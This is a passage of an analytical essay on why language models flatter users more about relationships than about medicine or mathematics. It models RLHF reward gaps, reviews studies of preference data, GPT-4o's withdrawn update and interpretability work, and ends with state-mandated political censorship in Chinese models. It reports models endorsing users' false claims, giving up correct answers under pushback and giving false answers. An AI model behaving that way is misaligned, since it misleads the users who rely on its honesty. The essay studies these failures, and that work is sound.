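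Suppose the reward model can distinguish right claims from wrong ones about health but not about relationships. For wrong claims about health, it learns a gap of ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.85, which favours correction. For relationships, it can learn only one gap for both right and wrong claims. The agreeing reply wins 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62% of those comparisons, so the gap is ln(0.62/0.38) = 0.49, which favours agreement. Reward would then encourage sycophancy about relationships and discourage it about health, although the raters had the same preferences on both.

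The numbers are invented, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise the same possibility. If a dataset is full of valid claims, training can rightly reward agreement with them and still teach a model that agreement in general brings reward.

Reward models sometimes favour agreement with false claims. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* describes a test in which researchers added a user's mistaken view to factual questions. For each question, a language model wrote 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and the researchers scored the replies with publicly available reward models. The endorsing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts, so even among questions with known answers, the rewards favoured agreement with the user on some and correction on others.

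### How optimisation changes the odds

The next step is to work out what a given reward gap does to a model's behaviour. Let π₀(*y*) be the probability that the starting model gives reply *y* to some prompt, π(*y*) the probability after training, and *r*(*y*) the reward. A developer wants high rewards, but also wants to keep the model close to where it started. As Rafailov and colleagues explain, the reward model is accurate only for replies similar to those it learned from, and a model free to chase reward may end up giving only a few high-scoring replies. The standard objective is therefore to maximise

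Σ π(*y*) *r*(*y*) − β Σ π(*y*) log[π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)].

The first sum is the average reward. The second, the KL divergence, measures how much the new model differs from the starting one, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalized.

To find the maximum, we can follow the derivation in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026). Raising π(*y*) slightly changes the objective at the rate

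*r*(*y*) − β(log[π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)] + 1).

At the maximum, this rate must be the same for every reply. If it were higher for one reply than for another, shifting a little probability to the first would improve the total. Setting the rate equal to a constant and rearranging gives

log π(*y*) = log π₀(*y*) + *r*(*y*)/β + constant.

The constant is the same for every reply to the prompt, so it disappears when we subtract the equation for the accurate reply from the equation for the agreeing one. What remains is

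log-odds of agreement after training = log-odds before + *g*/β.

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the agreeing reply's probability to the accurate reply's. The table applies the result to four invented subjects, with β = 0.5 and only these two replies possible.

| Subject | Log-odds before | Reward gap | Log-odds after | Agreement before | Agreement after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
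| A | −4 | 1 | −2 | 2% | 12% |
| B | −1 | 1 | 1 | 27% | 73% |
| C | −1 | 0 | −1 | 27% | 27% |
| D | −1 | −1 | −3 | 27% | 5% |

Training rewarded agreement equally on subjects A and B and multiplied the odds of agreement by about 7.4 on each. The model now agrees with the user in about one reply in eight on A and nearly three in four on B. The distortion is uneven because the starting model was already more inclined to agree on B. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* adds that reward hardly increases agreement if the starting model is nearly certain of its answer whatever the user thinks.

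Subjects B, C and D show the effect of the reward gap. The model started out the same on all three, and only raters' preferences have made it differ between them.

A small gap can have a large effect when the penalty is weak. With β = 0.1, a gap of 0.2 also adds 2 to the log-odds and raises agreement from 27% to 73%, although only 55% of raters preferred the agreeing reply. The modest margins in real preference data could therefore matter more than they seem. In HH-RLHF, when one reply was more validating than the other, raters chose it 59% of the time, which implies a gap of roughly 0.36. That gap would about double the odds of agreement at β = 0.5 and multiply them by 37 at β = 0.1. This conversion is crude because it ignores all other differences between the replies, and β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards.

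*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out that this result has the form of Bayes' rule. The starting model is the prior, and e^(*r*/β) takes the place of the likelihood, the term that normally carries the evidence. Raters' approval therefore changes the odds of a reply in the same way as evidence for it would, whether they approved because the reply was true or because it was pleasant to read.

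Because a real prompt has many possible replies, the average reward gap can be misleading. Suppose nine in ten agreeing replies score 0 and the tenth, which is unusually charming, scores 3, while every accurate reply scores 0.5. Agreeing replies average only 0.3. With a strong penalty, β = 5, training slightly reduces the odds of agreement. With a weak one, β = 0.5, it raises them about fifteenfold, because the few charming replies gain so much probability. The same rewards can therefore discourage or encourage sycophancy, depending on how hard a developer optimises.

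### Where real training departs from the formula

The formula assumes that each prompt can be optimised separately. In real training, all prompts share one set of weights, so a change that earns reward on one prompt also alters the replies to others. The reward gap on a subject therefore only partly determines the model's behaviour on that subject. A model rewarded for warmth about burglaries or break-ups may become more agreeable about medication too, even if no rater approved of that. Conversely, rewarding corrections about medication may make it franker about relationships.

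Training also doesn't reach the optimum for each prompt. According to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), common algorithms optimize objectives that only approximate the standard one. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when the penalty is weak and the model can't represent the ideal distribution, training may collapse onto a few successful replies. On a subject where flattering replies score well, the model could end up giving one stock form of reassurance.

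Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small open model, Llama 3.2 3B, with rewards from an AI judge. They had Claude Opus write the judge's grading instructions for 20 values, such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony nevertheless rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For comparison, the researchers also trained models on instructions that favoured the opposite of each value.

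After 1,000 training steps, the models rewarded for the values agreed inappropriately with 39.9% of the test prompts, compared with 36.9% for the others. The rate was higher for all 20 values. The difference grew from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 1.7 at step 500 and just under 3 at the end, so the models had probably not reached an optimum. The researchers had picked these values because they were likely to make a judge favour sycophancy, and 20 values chosen at random had mixed effects. The experiment shows that rewarding a pleasant quality can increase sycophancy, but not how often this happens by accident.

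Developers can also use a reward model without changing any weights, by generating several replies and keeping the one with the highest score. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* reports that generating more replies increased sycophancy on prompts where agreeing replies scored higher on average than corrective ones, and reduced it where corrective replies scored higher.

### What users reward

Paid raters are only one source of preferences. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied how people respond to sycophancy about personal conflicts. In one experiment, 804 participants read about a conflict in which the consensus was that the user had behaved badly, and then read an AI reply that either endorsed the user's behaviour or didn't. In another, 800 participants spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives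 with a model the researchers had made either sycophantic or not.

In both experiments, participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. Those who had discussed their own conflicts with it were more convinced that they were in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and less willing to repair the relationship. A developer who trained on such ratings would reward replies that made people less critical of themselves.

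This is good evidence that users can favour sycophancy about relationships, but the experiments covered no other subject, so they don't show that users favour it less elsewhere. There is some reason to expect this difference. As Cheng and colleagues note, personal questions have no answer key, which makes flattery hard for a user to recognise. But someone whose program crashes after the model has praised it has a reason to give a poor rating.

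The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 shows that adding users' approval to a model's rewards can have bad results even when the company means well. OpenAI explains that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own. In tests, a small number of users seemed to like the new model, while some of the company's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation that tracked sycophancy, and it released the update on the basis of the users' response. The released model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI acknowledged that qualities such as being supportive can have unintended side effects.

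When a developer combines several reward signals, the overall gap between the rewards for agreement and correction is a weighted sum of the gaps in each signal. Suppose the main signal favours correction by 0.2 about quarrels and by 0.8 about doses of medicine, while users' ratings favour agreement by 0.6 on both. If the developer gives the main signal a weight of 0.7 and users' ratings 0.3, the gap becomes 0.7 × (−0.2) + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.04 for quarrels and 0.7 × (−0.8) + 0.3 × 0.6 = −0.38 for doses. The combined reward now favours agreement about quarrels but still favours correction about doses, even though users' ratings favour agreement equally on both subjects.

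It is unclear whether anything like this happened with GPT-4o, because OpenAI gives no figures by subject. The update also changed other things, including how the model used its memory of past conversations. The episode supports the claim that a change in reward can make a model more sycophantic overall, but it does less to explain why the increase might be greater on some subjects.

### Unevenness from the data alone

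When the reward gap is zero, as on subject C, the formula leaves the starting odds unchanged. Any difference between two such subjects comes from the text and demonstrations the model learned from. Such a difference is the counterpart of cold bias in people. It isn't motivated, because nobody's approval helped produce it.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* doesn't count an error as sycophancy if the model also makes it when the user takes no position. Asking the question neutrally identifies those errors. But it doesn't identify every distortion that comes from data, because a model may also have learned from ordinary text to agree with whoever is speaking. That habit appears only when the user expresses a view, so it looks the same as the result of rewarding agreement. Yang and colleagues found that most of the sycophancy they measured was present before preference training, so the habit may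 be common.

Researchers could separate the effects of data and reward by testing a model before and after training that rewards agreement. Suppose that before this training, the model gives a certain wrong answer 5% of the time when the question is neutral and 15% of the time when the user suggests that answer. After training, the first rate is still 5%, but the second has risen to 40%. The 5% is ordinary error, the next 10 percentage points come from a habit of agreement learned from text, and the remaining 25 come from the later training. If that training also included new demonstrations, the researchers would have to separate their effect from that of the rewards.

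Reward can also create unevenness by removing errors. If a misconception is equally common in text about two subjects, and raters reliably penalize it in only one, the model will keep its original rate of error on the other. Someone who saw only the finished model might conclude that training had encouraged the error on that subject, when it had just failed to correct it.

The part of the distortion that comes from rewarding agreement is closer to motivated bias, because it depends on what people wanted to hear. But those people were the raters and users whose choices shaped the rewards, and explaining the distortion through training does not require the model to want anything.

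### Causes that shape and causes that trigger

When a chatbot flatters somebody, the rewards that affected it are already in the past, unlike the mother's wish. Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, distinguished triggering causes from structuring causes, which makes sense of this difference. When someone moves a computer mouse, the movement is the triggering cause of the cursor's motion. The hardware and the program are structuring causes, which explain why moving the mouse has that effect.

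Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, illustrates the distinction with a thermostat. A fall in temperature below 68 degrees Fahrenheit triggers the thermostat to turn on the heater, but it doesn't explain why the thermostat turns on the heater and not the washing machine. To explain that, we need to know how someone connected the thermostat.

A user's message is a triggering cause of a model's reply, while data and reward are structuring causes. When we ask why a model flattered a user, we could be asking about either kind of cause. It may have flattered her today and not yesterday because today she asserted her view and yesterday she only asked a question. To explain why the model flatters users who make assertions about their partners but corrects users who make assertions about doses, we have to look at its training.

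An experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues shows both kinds of cause. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before a message containing a questionable claim raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points across 14 models, while another person's profile made little difference. The user's profile was a trigger, since adding it changed the replies without changing any weights. But the increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The models received the same profiles and messages, so the difference must come from how their developers had built and trained them.

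Dretske used the distinction more ambitiously. He thought that a person's reasons are structuring causes, which explain behaviour through what the person has learned. Ludwig objects that we could still use reasons to explain the actions of somebody who came into existence five minutes ago, with no history of learning. Similarly, if an exact copy of a model's weights came about by chance, it would flatter users about the same subjects without having been trained. Training explains how the actual weights formed, but it doesn't rule out that they now contain something that works like an intention. The training account therefore needs the further claim that the pattern can be explained without one.

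### "It was rewarded for approval"

The fact that developers rewarded models for users' approval does not by itself explain where distortion occurs, because people may have approved just as much of being told that their medication plans were fine. "She wanted it to be true" fails to explain the mother's case for the same reason, since she also wanted the doctor to be wrong.

An account that gives the starting odds and the reward gap for each subject avoids this weakness, because both can differ between the quarrel and the dose. Those differences explain how the same reward could lead to flattery about one and hardly any about the other. If the starting odds, the reward gap and β are the same on two subjects, the formula gives the same amount of agreement on both. Any remaining difference would have to come from training on other prompts or from something the account leaves out.

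Bermúdez could ask again, this time about why the reward gaps differ. The answer might be that raters knew an overdose was dangerous but had heard only one side of the quarrel. We could then ask why the raters were more careful about danger, and a reasonable answer would be that mistakes about danger can do more harm. Such questions could continue, but they are about the people who wrote the text and judged the replies. None of the answers requires the model to have an intention, just as Mele's explanation of Don's two opportunities to deceive himself did not require Don to have one.

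So far, this answers the objection only in outline. Explaining why Claude was more sycophantic about relationships than about most other subjects would require measuring how Anthropic's model responded to such messages before reward-based training, and how Anthropic's rewards scored agreement on each subject. Public preference datasets suggest what direction some of those differences between subjects might take, but they come from other raters and may differ a great deal from the data used to train Claude.

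## Whether the training account predicts the pattern or only fits it afterwards

If the figures had been reversed, with Claude flattering users about their medication and being frank about their relationships, someone who holds the training account could have explained that just as easily. They could have said that people online are credulous about home remedies, or that raters knew more about break-ups than about pharmacology. If "something in the data" fits every possible pattern, it is no better an explanation than an intention that someone proposes after seeing where the distortion was.

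The log-odds formula doesn't remove this worry by itself. Rates of 25% for relationships and about 7% for other subjects correspond to log-odds of −1.1 and −2.6, a difference of 1.5. The formula fits these rates if the starting log-odds differed by 1.5 and reward made no difference, if the starting odds were equal and *g*/β differed by 1.5, or if both contributed in any proportion. If the rates had been reversed, we could have fitted them too by changing the signs.

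The formula predicts the pattern only if researchers measure its quantities first. They can estimate the starting odds by sampling replies from the model before reward training, and the reward gap by scoring agreeing and accurate replies. β is the same for every subject, so they can estimate it from one subject and predict the rest. If they plot the change in the log-odds of agreement on each subject against that subject's reward gap, the points should lie near a straight line through zero with a slope of 1/β. Widely scattered points, or a line that sloped the wrong way, would count against the account. Researchers can also change the data or the reward and see whether the distortion changes as the account predicts.

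### Predictions made in advance

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* made one such prediction. The researchers first measured the reward gap on each prompt, using replies from one model. They then used a different model to test how choosing the highest-scoring of many replies affects sycophancy. The gaps correctly predicted where sycophancy would rise or fall.

The prediction was fairly likely to hold, since choosing replies by a score that favours agreement will usually produce agreement. It could have failed, because a few replies with unusually high scores can reverse the effect of an average. But *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* reports that positive gaps were about equally common across its factual benchmarks, so the test does little to explain why some subjects are worse than others.

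Before training any models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose the 20 values their AI judge would reward, which made their prediction riskier. If each result had been an independent coin toss, all 20 would have matched the prediction only about once in a million attempts. But they predicted the overall amount of sycophancy, not how it would be distributed across subjects.

The gap and push that Yao and colleagues measured could yield a prediction about subjects. They sorted questions into five groups by the gap, meaning how far the model's correct answer led a particular wrong one. When the prompt included "I think the answer is X", the push towards X varied by at most a factor of two or three between the groups, while the gap grew several-fold. How often the model changed its answer therefore depended mostly on the gap.

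If a user's remark reduces the lead by 2 on every question, and the lead is below 2 on 10% of mathematics questions and 60% of law questions, the model should change about 10% of its mathematics answers and 60% of its law answers. Researchers could measure the leads by asking the questions neutrally, before any user expressed a view. If the prediction held, explaining the unevenness would not require a special habit of deferring to people about law, or an intention to do so. This test would be a good way to re-examine GPT-4's uneven deference to false experts, provided the same kind of expert spoke in every subject.

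### How much of the gap pushback explains

Anthropic thinks Claude was more sycophantic about relationships because users pushed back more often. They did so in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15% in other subjects. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. Anthropic thinks training Claude to be helpful and empathetic makes it harder for Claude to stay neutral when a user pushes back and Claude has heard only one side of the story.

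We can calculate how much of the difference the extra pushback explains, if we assume that pushback has the same effect in every subject. Multiplying the difference in its frequency by the difference it makes gives

(0.21 − 0.15) × (18 − 9) ≈ 0.5 percentage points.

The gap between relationships and the overall rate was 16 points. The greater frequency of pushback therefore accounts for about a thirtieth of it.

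A slightly different assumption, based on the log-odds account, is that pushback multiplies the odds of sycophancy by the same factor in every subject. Going from 9% to 18% multiplies the odds by about 2.2. If the same factor applies to conversations about relationships, where the overall rate is 25%, the rate there is about 22% without pushback and 38% with it. Reducing the frequency of pushback from 21% to 15% would then lower the overall rate by only about one percentage point.

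Pushback might have a much stronger effect when the subject is a relationship. For this to explain the whole gap, Claude would have to be sycophantic in 9% of relationship conversations without pushback and about 85% of those with it. But relationship conversations made up roughly a sixth of all conversations with pushback, and the average rate of sycophancy across all of these was 18%. If the rate was 85% for relationships, it could be only about 5% for other subjects. Pushback would then have to make Claude slightly less sycophantic about everything except relationships. A stronger effect could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

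Spirituality had the highest rate of sycophancy, at 38%, although users pushed back most often about relationships. So even if pushback affects sycophancy within a conversation, its frequency does not predict which subjects have the highest rates.

The one-sidedness of users' accounts is a more promising explanation. Anthropic found that Claude often agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong, and that it sometimes helped users read romantic intent into ordinary friendly behaviour. In both cases, Claude had only the user's version of events. But complaints about bosses, landlords and siblings are often one-sided too. Researchers could have a grader rate how one-sided each conversation is, without seeing Claude's replies, and then compare equally one-sided conversations on different subjects. If Claude flattered users about landlords as often as about husbands, one-sidedness would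 explain more than the subject does.

### Retraining on relationships

Anthropic also tried to change the behaviour. It chose relationships over spirituality because sycophantic conversations about relationships were more numerous, although the rate was lower. It identified ways users had pushed back, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail, and used them to invent scenarios about relationships. Claude wrote two replies to each scenario, and another instance of Claude graded how well they followed the company's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave.

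Anthropic used this training for Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. In its tests, Opus 4.7 gave sycophantic relationship guidance half as often as Opus 4.6. Sycophancy also fell across the other guidance subjects, which the scenarios had not covered.

The tests used real conversations in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic. The new model received part of each conversation as if it had written the earlier replies itself, which makes it harder to change course. But the choice of conversations may favour new models. A model that was just as sycophantic as its predecessors, but in different situations, would do better than they did on conversations chosen because they had failed.

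Anthropic says it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data, because many other things changed between the models. A controlled experiment would train one copy of a model on the relationship scenarios, a second copy on similar scenarios about health, and a third on neither. The training account predicts that the first copy would improve most on relationships and the second most on health.

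Training can reduce sycophancy in every subject and still leave the pattern as uneven as before. Suppose it lowers the rate of sycophancy about relationships from 25% to 12.5%, which multiplies the odds by 3/7. If it multiplies the odds in other subjects by the same factor, their rate falls from 7% to about 3%. Claude would be franker about everything, but the odds of sycophancy about relationships would still be more than four times as high as elsewhere. To show that training on a subject explains its place in the pattern, researchers would have to find that the log-odds of sycophancy changed more in that subject than in others.

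### How a rewarded habit spreads

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a better-documented case of spread, although the habit is verbal and not a form of sycophancy. After the release of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI later found that the chatbot's "Nerdy" personality, which users could select, produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, which works out to about 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere.

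OpenAI then compared replies to the same training tasks with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score replies with those words higher. OpenAI looked for this gap only after noticing the habit, but the comparison could still have refuted the explanation, because the reward might have scored both kinds of reply the same.

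The developers had applied this reward only when the model was using the Nerdy personality, but during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without the personality. A version of the log-odds formula that treats each prompt separately would have predicted no increase in those replies, since they had not earned the reward. The increase makes sense if the prompts share weights and training raised the log-odds of mentioning goblins by a similar amount on all of them. If the rate tripled from 1% to 3% with the personality and from 0.01% to 0.03% without it, both changes would add about 1.1 to the log-odds. The habit would grow in both settings but remain about a hundred times as common with the personality as without it.

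The habit also passed from one model to another. OpenAI found many examples of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data, and explains that developers can reuse replies generated during reinforcement learning as fine-tuning data. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. An effect of reward in one model can therefore become part of the starting odds in the next. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training.

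One explanation of such spread is that training changes the character a model presents, not just its behaviour on a task. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) describes this idea, known as the Persona Selection Model, in which a model learns from its pretraining text to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. If training on relationships makes the assistant a franker character, we should expect it to be franker about money too. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) includes a more controlled study of spread, in which researchers train habits under some prompts and look for them under others.

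*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that fine-tuning four models on sycophantic answers raised broader misbehaviour, including on tests of deception, by less than five percentage points. This suggests that training a model to agree with users need not make it worse in every way, though it doesn't tell us how far sycophancy itself would spread from one subject to another.

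Appealing to spread is also how the training account could most easily become untestable again. Yang and colleagues tested how often models agreed with users' opinions on politics, philosophy and research on language technology. The largest increase for one model, OLMo 3, was 11.7 percentage points and came in the last stage of training, which rewards answers that a program can check. That stage isn't meant to reward agreement with anyone's politics. A habit may have spread from the checkable tasks, but if we can say this whenever a prediction based on the reward gap fails, no result would count against the account. Researchers would need to show which rewarded behaviour had spread, for example by repeating the last stage without some of its tasks.

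### Tracing sycophancy to training examples

The clearest intervention on preference data also used OLMo 3, whose training data are public. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked models 1,000 multiple-choice questions that all of them answered correctly, then challenged the answers in 11 ways, such as "Are you sure?" OLMo 3 gave up its correct answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% of the time after direct preference optimization.

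In nearly half of the preference data, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every preferred reply and a very small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected reply. The large model generally writes better replies, but it was also 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one on this test. When the researchers trained OLMo 3 on these pairs alone, it gave up 35% of its correct answers. When they swapped the labels, so that training favoured the small model's replies, it gave up 0.6%. Both runs used the same prompts and replies, so the difference must come from which replies the training favoured.

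The researchers also trained 15 models on preferred and rejected replies written by different pairs of "teachers". The logarithm of the ratio of the two teachers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. Because the teachers' rates can be measured before training, this is the kind of prediction the training account needs.

We can also use the swapped labels to check the log-odds formula. If model C writes the preferred replies and model R the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the labels is

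*r*(*y*) = log[*p*_C(*y*)/*p*_R(*y*)],

where *p*_C and *p*_R are the probabilities that each model gives the reply. With one agreeing and one accurate reply, the reward gap is the log-odds of agreement in C minus the log-odds in R. Swapping the labels reverses its sign. The formula therefore predicts that the two kinds of training will move OLMo 3's log-odds by equal amounts in opposite directions.

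| Training | Gave up correct answers | Log-odds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 12% | −2.0 | |
| Large model's replies preferred | 35% | −0.6 | +1.4 |
| Small model's replies preferred | 0.6% | −5.1 | −3.1 |

The formula gets the direction of a model's movement right but not the size. This isn't very surprising, since real training only approximates the formula, but it is a reason to trust the formula more on direction than on size.

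Someone who searched the data for flattery would have predicted the wrong direction of change. An AI judge found agreement with the user in 5.9% of the preferred replies and 6.4% of the rejected ones. When only one reply in a pair endorsed a false premise, that reply was preferred just 10.6% of the time. The preferences visible in the data favoured correcting the user, but the model became more likely to give in when challenged. Researchers who measure reward gaps in advance should use the same kind of exchange in which they will later measure distortion.

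Blank and colleagues then tried to find the examples responsible by comparing a model's internal activity on each one with the change that training had produced. Removing the 60,000 examples that matched best did not reduce sycophancy, and a random 75,000 pairs were enough to produce the full effect. At the level of examples, an explanation of this case can hardly be more specific than "something in the data". That explanation is still testable, because swapping the labels could have left the model's behaviour unchanged.

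These results seem to conflict with those of Yang and colleagues, who found that the same stage raised OLMo 3's rate of giving up correct answers only from 60.5% to 63.8%. They used questions about mathematics and medicine and stronger rebuttals, so the two tests may have measured somewhat different behaviours. Both studies found that another open model, Tülu 3, became slightly less sycophantic at this stage. When Blank and colleagues replaced its preference data with pairs of replies from the large and small Qwen models, its sycophancy more than doubled, so preference training can evidently raise or lower sycophancy depending on which models wrote the replies.

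Yang and colleagues also traced sycophancy to data, using a different method. They compared a model's internal activity when it gave the answer a user favoured with its activity when it gave the other. Then they scored training examples by how strongly they produced the same difference. In all three model families, the four highest-scoring datasets came from supervised fine-tuning. High-scoring examples often involved personas, named individuals and words such as "glad" and "pleased", while low-scoring ones were drier and more factual. If text about people's lives is warmer in this way, a model could start out more agreeable about relationships than about mathematics.

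Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their scores don't prove the examples caused anything. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that, in tracing generally, estimates of an example's influence on a model can correspond only weakly to what happens when researchers remove the example or change its weight. The scores would be much better evidence if someone rewrote the warm examples in a drier style, retrained the model, and found that it flattered people less about their relationships.

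### One tendency or several

How far the effects of retraining spread may depend on whether sycophancy is a single tendency. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, found that sycophantic agreement, sycophantic praise and genuine agreement each correspond to a different direction in a model's internal activity. The researchers could strengthen or weaken one of these behaviors without affecting the others. Training a model to stop overpraising business plans might therefore leave it just as willing to accept a false claim about the law.

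The division may be even finer. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, studied three proposed kinds of sycophancy in 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier given only the text of the replies identified the kind correctly 57.8% of the time, but the model's internal activity separated the three kinds perfectly from the fourteenth layer onward. Perfect separation is weak evidence unless it holds for new examples, because a model's activity can have thousands of dimensions, enough to divide 948 points in almost any way. But Jain and colleagues also found that the three kinds relied on different parts of the model's attention mechanism, which is better evidence that they are distinct.

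There is also evidence of a shared part. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), researchers removed a small part of a model and then tested the model on questions they had not used to choose that part. The last column of the table is calculated from the paper's sycophancy rates.

| Pressure from the user | Before | After | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants a particular answer | 82.6% | 56.4% | −1.30 |
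| Challenges the model's answer | 35.6% | 13.6% | −1.26 |
| Gives an argument for a wrong answer | 76.8% | 47.0% | −1.32 |

Removing random parts made almost no difference. The falls in percentage points range from 22 to 30, but the changes in log-odds are nearly identical. We would expect this if one shared component added about 1.3 to the log-odds of giving in, whatever form the pressure took. With only three rates, the match could be a coincidence. Much sycophancy also remained in every row.

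What remained may differ between the rows. When the user wanted a particular answer, firmly telling the model not to be sycophantic reduced the rate from 82.6% to 46.0%, which was better than removing part of the model. The same instruction did not help when the user gave an argument. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* also describes a sycophancy detector trained on users' incorrect suggestions. It performed no better than chance on quite different kinds of pressure unless the researchers reset its threshold.

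A mixture of shared and separate parts means that the log-odds account may need different starting odds and a different reward gap for each kind of sycophancy within a subject. It also limits how well leads can predict sycophancy. Yao and colleagues found that when a user suggested a wrong answer after the model had already given the right one, the models with further training switched to it on 61–100% of questions, compared with 12–52% when the suggestion came with the question. Several of them gave up answers with a large lead almost as often as answers with a small one. Only Qwen2.5 Instruct was much more likely to keep an answer that had a large lead. For most of these models, knowing how sure they were about law and mathematics would help predict where they would accept a false claim in a question, but not where they would back down in an argument.

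## Whether an intention, in the developer or in the model, selects where distortion occurs

Some models avoid or slant certain subjects because people decided that they should. China's State Administration for Market Regulation and its Standardization Administration wrote such a decision into *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard that took effect in November 2025. Companies must make their models refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously invite "illegal and unhealthy information", and answer all others. They may not train a model on a source of text if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or unhealthy. The rules for people who label training data for safety should cover 31 listed types of risk, and at least 90% of a model's sampled output must be free of all of them.

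The standard came too late to shape the models that researchers have tested for political censorship, which date from 2023 to early 2025. But Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, describe earlier measures, in force since August 2023, that require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that incites subversion or separatism. The regulator also audits companies' models, focusing strongly on their answers to politically sensitive questions. We therefore have evidence of an intention without looking at any model's answers.

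### Which subjects and languages the models avoid

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four models developed in China and five developed in the United States, in up to 100 separate conversations each. When the questions were in Chinese, refusal rates ranged from 10% to 60% for the Chinese models, with DeepSeek at about 36%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time. Some of the answers the models did give were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom the Chinese government imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist.

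The two groups of models differed much less on 30 less sensitive questions. If the Chinese models were just more cautious or less capable, they should have refused those more often too. Models also refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. So the gaps that decades of censorship have left in Chinese text can't be the whole explanation. Pan and Xu warn that their study is observational and doesn't establish that regulation caused the refusals.

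In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) studied DeepSeek-R1, a model that normally writes out its reasoning before it answers. They gave it 30 questions on each of 96 sensitive topics, and it censored every question on 66 of them. They counted as censorship both refusals and stock answers in praise of China, which usually came without any reasoning.

Naseh and colleagues also collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored, after removing any that one of three other models treated as harmful. When they translated these prompts, R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. The rate in English was 100% because they had kept only prompts that R1 censored in English. A developer who wanted R1 to avoid the Tiananmen Square protests would presumably want it to avoid them in Farsi too. Naseh and colleagues suggest that the differences may reflect how much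 attention each language received in training. The developer's intention therefore explains the choice of subjects better than it explains the differences between languages.

Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, found much less suppression in the same model. They asked R1 in Chinese to comment on 646 topics, and counted a topic as suppressed if its key words appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. This happened with 72 topics, or 11%, and another 12 received no answer. The rate is lower than in the other study partly because an official stock answer that names the topic doesn't count as suppression.

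Suppression was most frequent on law, politics and history, and the researchers detected none on technology or the environment. Chinese authorities had censored at least one article on every topic in the set, so R1's pattern was not simply a copy of theirs. But the environmental group contained only 15 topics. If every topic had an 11% chance of suppression, a group of that size would have no suppressed topics about one time in six.

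Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, asked 14 models about 2,371 political figures in up to six languages. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused most often when asked about Chinese figures, and the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often when asked about people born in Russia. But Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries. DeepSeek and Qwen also refused more in Arabic than in any other language, and it is hard to see why a Chinese company would plan that difference. Some of the refusals were only replies that the model had no information about the person, which may be more common in languages with less training data. Noels and colleagues note that it is often impossible to tell from a model's output whether anyone intended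 the censorship.

### What the developer's intention adds

Mele's challenge to the intentionalist was that whatever leads to an intention in one case and not in another might explain the bias directly. It mostly can't explain political censorship that way. The Tiananmen Square protests differ from the blockage of the Suez Canal in that the Chinese government doesn't want people to discuss them. This could affect a model's answers through the text it learned from or through what its developer did. The text could account for a slant or for gaps in the model's knowledge, but it is much less likely to explain why a model refuses questions about quite different people in the same words, which probably required somebody to want the model to refuse.

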